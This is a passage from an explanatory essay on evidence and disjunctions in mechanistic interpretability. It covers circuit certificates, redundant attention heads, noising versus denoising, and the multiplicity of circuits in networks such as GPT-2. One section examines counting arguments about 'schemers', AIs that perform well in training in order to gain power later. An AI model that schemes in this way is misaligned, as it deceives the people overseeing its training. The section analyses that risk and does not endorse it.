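Researchers often use a simpler method, testing every candidate on one batch of prompts and reporting whether any exceeds the threshold. He and colleagues found that this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. The more candidates are tested, the more likely it is that some set will exceed the threshold by chance. Their own certificate accepted no false claims in 3,600 audits of false claims about the language models.

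Denying such a disjunction can take many more interventions than asserting one. Showing that no pair of heads suffices requires evidence against every pair, which took between about 110,000 and 330,000 interventions in the larger models. For the same models and tasks, certifying that some larger set did suffice, at the same 90 percent threshold, took about 14,000 at most.

The certificate's 5 percent is the rate at which the rule would assert false claims. We would still need a prior to turn that rate into a probability for this particular claim. The certificate can also establish that a few heads carry the answer without identifying the algorithm the network uses to compute it.

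### Two networks with the same unknown algorithm

One can also use a disjunction about algorithms without resolving it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying it. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They count the two networks as using the same algorithm if a network's internal representations are no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network.

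To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They built 100 networks from each program. All 600 were at least 96 percent accurate, so it was impossible to tell from accuracy which network used which program, but it was possible with the method. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of sorting networks averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

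They then compared language models on the task of choosing the right name. Comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while comparisons within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

Suppose a small and a large arithmetic network each use either the clock or the pizza algorithm, and the method finds them indistinguishable. This supports "both use the clock or both use the pizza" but may favour neither disjunct, just as June learned that her daughters had the same result without learning anything about whether either had passed. The disjunction is still useful, because anything a researcher later discovers about the smaller network's algorithm should also hold for the larger one. But the method relies on researchers correctly identifying which components lie outside the circuit, because changing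 a component that matters could produce a variant with a different algorithm.

### Counting hidden goals

In the largest of He and colleagues' audits, some disjunctions contained up to 10²⁶ sets of heads, which raises the question of whether the number of disjuncts is itself a reason to believe a disjunction. A well-known argument about AI systems with hidden goals, which Joe Carlsmith discusses in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, seems to imply that it is. Carlsmith uses "schemer" to mean an AI that performs well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. According to the argument, an AI with almost any long-term goal could have this reason to perform well, whereas only a narrow range of goals would lead to good performance directly. There are therefore many more ways to be a schemer than not to be one, so training that selects for good performance will probably produce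 a schemer.

Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of the argument, which treats all the goals as roughly equally likely, from a looser one that he takes more seriously. On the looser version, there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. The 59-hour clock, which has 3,481 possible sums, illustrates their point. If a network trains on 2,785 of them, there are 59⁶⁹⁶ (more than 10¹²³²) ways to answer the remaining 696, and only one is correct throughout. If all these ways were equally probable, the network would get an unseen sum right one time in 59, but real networks can get nearly all the unseen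 sums right. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer any of them.

Evan Hubinger replied that they should have counted the programs, or the settings of a network's weights, that produce a given pattern of answers. Far more settings produce simple patterns than complicated ones, so this count predicts that networks will generalise. The reply answers the objection about generalisation, but replaces the count of goals with a prior. The probability of a schemer then depends on how much of the space of weights leads to hidden goals, and on whether training samples that space evenly.

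The number of hidden goals does not by itself determine how probable it is that the AI has one of them. Suppose the intended goal has a prior of 0.2, a million hidden goals share a prior of 0.05, and goals that would lead to bad behaviour in training have the remaining 0.75. Suppose also that good behaviour is certain under the intended goal and under every hidden one. When the AI behaves well, the probability of the intended goal rises to 0.8 and that of "some hidden goal" to 0.2. Dividing the same 0.05 among a billion hidden goals would still give "some hidden goal" a probability of 0.2. If each of the million had started with the same prior as the intended goal, that probability would have been 0.999999. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the priors.

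Good behaviour gives incremental support to the disjunction "some hidden goal", but it also gives the intended goal the same fourfold increase in probability. In the terms of *Verdict*, the question is underdetermined.

So Belrose and Pope are right about the strict version, which commits what Norton calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy. But this doesn't show that hidden goals are improbable. A schemer would also do well on unseen inputs, so the fact that networks generalise is little evidence about which goal produces their good performance. The looser version may be correct, but "many ways" strengthens the case only if the combined probability of those ways is appreciable, and showing that requires evidence about what training tends to produce.

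The certificates of He and colleagues treat a long list of candidates in a compatible way. Each candidate gets a weight when the search proposes it, and the weights cannot add up to more than 1. Adding a candidate therefore makes the disjunction easier to certify only if the test results favour that candidate.

### When the inference is valid

In the A, B, C example, "A or B" had a probability of 0.962 after the network succeeded on unseen inputs. That probability depended on three assumptions, and the table shows the effect of each one failing separately.

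| Change to the example | Probability of "A or B" |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.962 |
| An unlisted general algorithm has a prior of 0.05, taken from C | 0.777 |
| Leaked test questions raise C's likelihood from 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.333 |
| A and B have priors of 0.01 each, and C has 0.98 | 0.671 |

The list of mechanisms has to be nearly exhaustive. An unlisted algorithm that also generalises explains success on unseen inputs as well as A and B do, so its probability rises by the same factor. If such an algorithm has a prior of 0.05, the probability of "A or B" can never exceed 0.8, however many tests the network passes. The researcher can avoid this problem by claiming only that the network has learned some general algorithm. That claim has a probability of 0.971 in this case and doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the right algorithm. In the dispute over group multiplication, a similarly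 broad claim would have been consistent with the third account.

The evidence also has to be improbable if none of the listed mechanisms is present. Leaked test questions can make it likely anyway, which a researcher can often prevent by generating new inputs and checking that none of them appears in the training data. For internal tests, the researcher can measure how often the same ablation causes failure in networks known to use none of the listed mechanisms.

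The priors need a better justification than the length of the list. They can be based on frequencies in similar networks or on facts about the design, such as the link between fixed attention and the pizza algorithm. A researcher who has neither can report results for a range of priors. If A and B each have the same prior, anywhere between 0.02 and 0.2, success on unseen inputs makes "A or B" more probable than not, but its probability exceeds 0.9 only in the upper part of that range.

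Finally, whatever she concludes from the disjunction must follow from each disjunct. Clock and pizza networks should both do well on further sums of the same kind, so she can predict that from "clock or pizza" alone. But she can't use the disjunction to predict which sums will go wrong first if she adds noise to the network's internal activity. In a pizza network, these should be the sums whose two numbers are nearly opposite on the circles the network relies on, while the clock algorithm gives no reason to expect that pattern.

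## Redundant circuits: when two parts of a network can do the same job

When a researcher says that a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, she normally means that it uses one of them and she doesn't know which. The "or" expresses her uncertainty, which a good enough experiment would remove. But an "or" can also describe the network itself. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, each pass the right name to the output, and the network answers correctly as long as at least one of them is working. Someone who knew everything about this network would still say that it needs A or B. As with Jane, who must sing or dance, the disjunction is required but neither disjunct is, because the network still answers correctly if only one head fails.

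The rules for rival hypotheses apply only to the first kind of "or", because "A can do the job" and "B can do the job" can both be true, as they are in the network with two heads. Each can have a probability close to 1, and evidence for one need not count against the other. A researcher who shows that A can do the job and concludes that B can't commits the fallacy of affirming a disjunct.

### Removing one part, then both

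The usual test is to ablate parts and see whether the network still works. In a redundant network the results are easy to misread.

| Parts removed | Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct answers | The network can do the task | Which parts it relies on |
| A | Correct answers | The network can do without A | Whether A does the job when present |
| B | Correct answers | The network can do without B | Whether B does the job when present |
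| A and B | Failure | The network needs at least one of them | Whether either one does the job itself |

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how the rows work together. Suppose there are four possibilities: only A can do the job, only B can, either can, or neither can and a third part does it. The first two have priors of 0.4 each, and the other two have priors of 0.1 each. Removing one part has no side effects, but removing both has a one-in-ten chance of breaking a network that uses neither.

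| Claim | Prior | After removing A | After also testing B's removal | After removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can do the job | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| Neither can | 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| A can | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| B can | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| A can or B can | 0.9 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.909 |

A researcher who stopped after the first removal would conclude that B probably does the job and A probably can't. After both single removals, the probability of "A can or B can" has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, so a researcher who only removes one part at a time has growing reason to look elsewhere in the network. Removing both parts together reverses this and raises the probability of each disjunct to 0.909. The two probabilities can add up to 1.82 only because both claims can be true together.

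The final figure depends on how often removing both parts would break a network that uses neither. If that chance were one in two instead of one in ten, the figure would be 0.667.

### Other explanations for the same results

Even if A can do the job, it may stay idle in ordinary use while the other part does all the work, and take over only when that part is missing. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, mentions two examples. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally supply the name. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensate for ablated ones, which they called the Hydra effect.

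Such self-repair makes single ablations hard to interpret. The drop in performance after removing A is A's contribution minus what the rest of the network compensates for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the amount of repair varies from one input to the next.

Removing both parts may also do general damage, so that the network fails even though neither part did the job. Hu and colleagues describe an example from zebra finches. If researchers suddenly silence a certain region of the bird's brain, its song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, which makes that region look more necessary than it is.

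Yavuz found something similar in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. Replacing the selected neurons' activity with what it had been on questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because their activity was nearly constant across questions. Zeroing them had therefore removed a steady signal that the model relied on, not information about a particular city, and the comparison with random neurons could not distinguish between the two.

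### Noising and denoising

Researchers can distinguish some of these explanations by copying activity in both directions between a run on a normal input and a run on a corrupted one. For example, the normal input could be the unfinished sentence about Mary, John and the drink, and the corrupted version could have Alice give the drink, so that the sentence no longer points to Mary. In noising, researchers run the normal input, replace the activity of some parts of the network with their activity from the corrupted run, and check whether the answer is lost. In denoising, they run the corrupted input, restore some parts to their normal activity, and check whether the answer comes back.

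In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use three kinds of logic gate to explain what each method misses. Each gate has a receiver, a part of the network that takes input from other parts. In an AND gate, the receiver responds only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input adds its own contribution. They built all three in a toy network with two inputs, where corrupting an input means setting it to zero. The table shows the receiver's output.

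| Gate | Both inputs normal | One corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Noising starts with both inputs normal and corrupts one. This changes the output of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, because the other input keeps the OR gate on. Denoising starts with both inputs corrupted and restores one, which turns the OR gate on but leaves the AND gate off. For these two gates, each method detects the inputs that the other misses, because an OR gate is off exactly when both inputs are off, just as an AND gate is on exactly when both are on. Both methods detect the inputs of an ADDER gate.

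A researcher who records only whether the final answer is right can mistake an ADDER for either of the other gates. Suppose the toy network answers correctly whenever the receiver's output exceeds 0.5. Either input is then enough, so the ADDER looks like an OR gate. If the output has to exceed 2, the network needs both inputs, so the ADDER looks like an AND gate. The researcher can avoid this mistake by also measuring how far the output drops.

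Denoising also helps distinguish between the explanations for the ablation table, which all predict the same results for noising. Restoring B means copying in B's activity from the normal run. If B was an idle backup, this copies in nothing useful.

| Explanation | Restore only A | Restore only B |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts are active and either suffices | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| B takes over only when A is missing | Correct answer | Failure |
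| A third part does the job | Failure | Failure |

These predictions assume that nothing else in the corrupted run blocks the signal on its way to the output. If A and another part form an AND gate, so that the output needs both signals, restoring A alone won't restore the output even though A matters.

### What a search for circuits leaves out

Networks have too many parts to test by hand, so researchers use programs to search for circuits. Most of these programs use noising to look for a small set of edges, the connections between parts, that keeps the network's output close to the original when everything else is corrupted. Researchers call such a circuit "faithful". This is a weaker requirement than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's faithfulness because it concerns only the output. A circuit is "complete" if removing it destroys the behaviour.

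Chen and colleagues derive two corollaries from their definitions. First, noising recovers whole AND and ADDER gates but not whole OR gates, while denoising recovers whole OR and ADDER gates but not whole AND gates. Second, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of each AND and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate, while the smallest with the best possible completeness contains every edge of each OR and ADDER gate but only one edge of each AND gate, because cutting one input switches an AND gate off.

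How a program treats an OR gate depends on its search method. A greedy program tests edges one by one and permanently drops any that make no difference. It drops the first edge of an OR gate because the second still works, and then keeps the second because no alternative is left. Programs that optimise all the edges together also keep one, since keeping both would make the circuit larger without improving it. Programs that estimate each edge's effect while all the others are intact miss both. So the evidence shows that either edge is enough, but the reported circuit contains only one of them or neither. If it contains one, which one depends on the order of the search or on random starting values.

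Chen and colleagues address this by running both kinds of test. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need to return about the same number of edges, or the method will mislabel some ADDER edges.

They tried this with three search programs on GPT-2 small. Among edges leading to the same receiver, removing a second AND edge added little to the damage done by the first, while removing a second ADDER edge added a lot. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this partly follows from how OR edges are labeled, since the label is given to edges that noising had missed.

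They also compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three language tasks. Removing a circuit found by the combined method did clearly more damage than removing one found by noising alone, as the second corollary predicts. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For the task with Mary and John, at 1,000 edges, noising circuits from different random starts differed from one another by more edges than combined circuits did: about 90 more with one program, 22 more with another and 5 more with the third.

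On average, the combined circuits reproduced the network's output about as well as noising circuits did. Their advantage is that they show which edges can replace one another. In GPT-2 small, the edges entering an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, while those entering an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. We would expect this if the OR gates are redundant.

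### Silencing one side of the brain or both

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with a region of the mouse's motor cortex that helps plan movements. In a 2016 experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, Li and colleagues trained mice to wait before making a movement. During the delay, the activity of neurons in both hemispheres predicted the movement. Each hemisphere might have maintained this activity by itself, the two might have held it redundantly, or each might have depended on the other.

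When the researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the expected pattern once the silencing stopped. When they silenced the region in both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Hu and colleagues conclude that either hemisphere could maintain the plan, and that the connection between them let one restore it in the other.

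This experiment is more informative than an ablation table because it tracked what happened inside the region after the silencing ended. General disruption could explain the failure after both sides were silenced. The recovery after one side was silenced is harder to explain that way, because the recovered plan needed a source, and silencing the other hemisphere as well prevented the recovery.

Hu and colleagues use the case to illustrate one of several steps from an observation to a mechanism. They advise researchers to ask how much a result depends on how they measured it, and whether neurons, circuits or something else is the right level of description. Researchers should then find out whether the network uses the information they can detect in a part, what operation the part performs, and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should check what stays the same when conditions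 change, and revise earlier answers if necessary.

A single ablation shows at most that a part matters. Telling a backup from an active duplicate requires a planned set of interventions, because the difference lies in how the parts depend on one another. These interventions also matter when different searches find different circuits, because the circuits may still share a mechanism.

### How many circuits can do the job

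In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of either algorithm should. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

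The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Méloux and colleagues describe many of these explanations as incompatible, but that depends on the claim. Their test shows that each of the 85 circuits computes XOR on its own, which can be true of all of them at once. The circuits conflict only if each is claimed to be the mechanism, and the test can't establish which one is. They add that a researcher who only wants to predict or control the network may not need to choose, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian forms of mechanics.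 If uniqueness matters, picking the smallest circuit won't provide it, because size alone did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found multiple circuits in GPT-2. Its method finds one circuit and then searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's edges. On the task with Mary and John, it produced two circuits that each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, or 4.1 percent of the edges in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. The method also found a circuit of only three edges. When the researchers excluded any one of the three, the search still found good circuits.

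*All Circuits Lead to Rome* contrasts these circuits with backup heads, which stay largely inactive until the main heads are removed, and concludes that several circuits coexist in normal operation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that each circuit can do the job, because testing a circuit by deleting all the edges outside it is itself a drastic intervention.

The two circuits don't behave like the inputs of a simple OR gate either. Each can do the job alone, but removing one from the full network cut accuracy to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between two names, even though most of the other circuit was still there. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the thousands of remaining edges may interfere once one circuit is gone.

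Yavuz looked for redundancy among individual neurons, using questions that take two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activity with their activity on an easier question, in this case "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". This made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Across three models with one to two billion parameters, the same procedure shifted the preference to the intermediate answer for 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never did.

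A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them. The smallest subset that changed the *Lion King* answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In Qwen3-1.7B, 3 of 10 questions had two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change the answer, as did 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

These subsets resemble the inputs of an ADDER gate with a threshold more closely than those of an OR gate. The neurons' effects mostly added up, and the answer changed once the total was large enough. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had been less confident, but for only 4 of the other 13. One would expect this difference from an ADDER, since a smaller lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. The result is only suggestive, though, because Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident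 answers after seeing some of the data.

### One mechanism or several

If many circuits can do the same job, they may be different mechanisms or different samples of a single mechanism. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions on this question.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then sees its beginning again and has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control set. They ran the same search program three times on each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared about 37 percent of their combined edges on average, and circuits from the same band shared only about 39 percent.

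Adding band-specific edges to the edges common to all five sets helped on the other sets 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. This is evidence against specialised mechanisms, under which edges found only for rare words, for example, should mainly help with rare words. In every model except the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal activity between bands also supported a common mechanism. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and their tests detected the difference.

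One result fits less well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92 percent on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72 percent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Their explanation is plausible, especially since the asymmetry did not appear in a second task, but it means that not all the circuits are interchangeable as they stand.

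Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, instead varied the method, including the search objective, the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, and the median pair shared 4 percent of their edges.

To find out whether such circuits could support the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Two circuits led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 percent, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next, at 28 percent, mainly to late ones. Even among circuits of equal size, and with size ignored in the statements, 27 percent of pairs still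 disagreed.

Mahale treats "early layers" and "late layers" as contradictory, and they are if they are claims about where the behaviour *mainly* arises. But if the network is redundant, the early layers and the late layers may each be able to produce the behaviour, and naming only one would be misleading.

Mahale tested whether the circuits were functionally the same by checking whether they got the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost that often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

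Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of their circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples, again leaving out the smallest model. But those circuits were right about 88 to 96 percent of the time on average, and two circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The transfer of edges between bands and the swapping of internal activity are stronger evidence for a common mechanism.

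Mahale's figures have their own weaknesses. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and over a quarter had 10,000. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one shares only 0.1 percent of the combined edges with it, so differences in size partly explain the low overlap. The least accurate circuits were right 51 percent of the time, and two circuits that close to chance will naturally differ in which examples they get right. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were about 95 percent accurate. But at that accuracy, a low kappa reflects only a few mistakes, and two versions of the same mechanism could make different mistakes if each had lost different minor edges. Conversely, a clock circuit and a pizza circuit that never made a mistake would agree on every example, even though they use different algorithms.

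The studies also differ in model, task and what they varied, so both may be right. One search program may keep finding versions of the same mechanism, while programs with different settings may find different mechanisms. Mahale plans to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160m, one of the models that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, but with the Mary and John task, so the result will not separate the effect of the task from that of the method.

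A more decisive experiment would use one model and one task, and collect circuits both by changing the inputs and by changing the method. It would compare only circuits of similar size and high accuracy, and score them all on the same prompts with the same kind of ablation. Each circuit would have to include only its selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the common practice of keeping every outgoing edge of each selected part can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hides differences between circuits.

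Researchers could then transplant activity from the steps of one circuit into the corresponding steps of the other. If the circuits share a mechanism, the output should change as expected from the transplanted activity. If the steps don't correspond, researchers should look for inputs on which the two circuits ought to fail differently, such as nearly opposite numbers for the clock and pizza algorithms.
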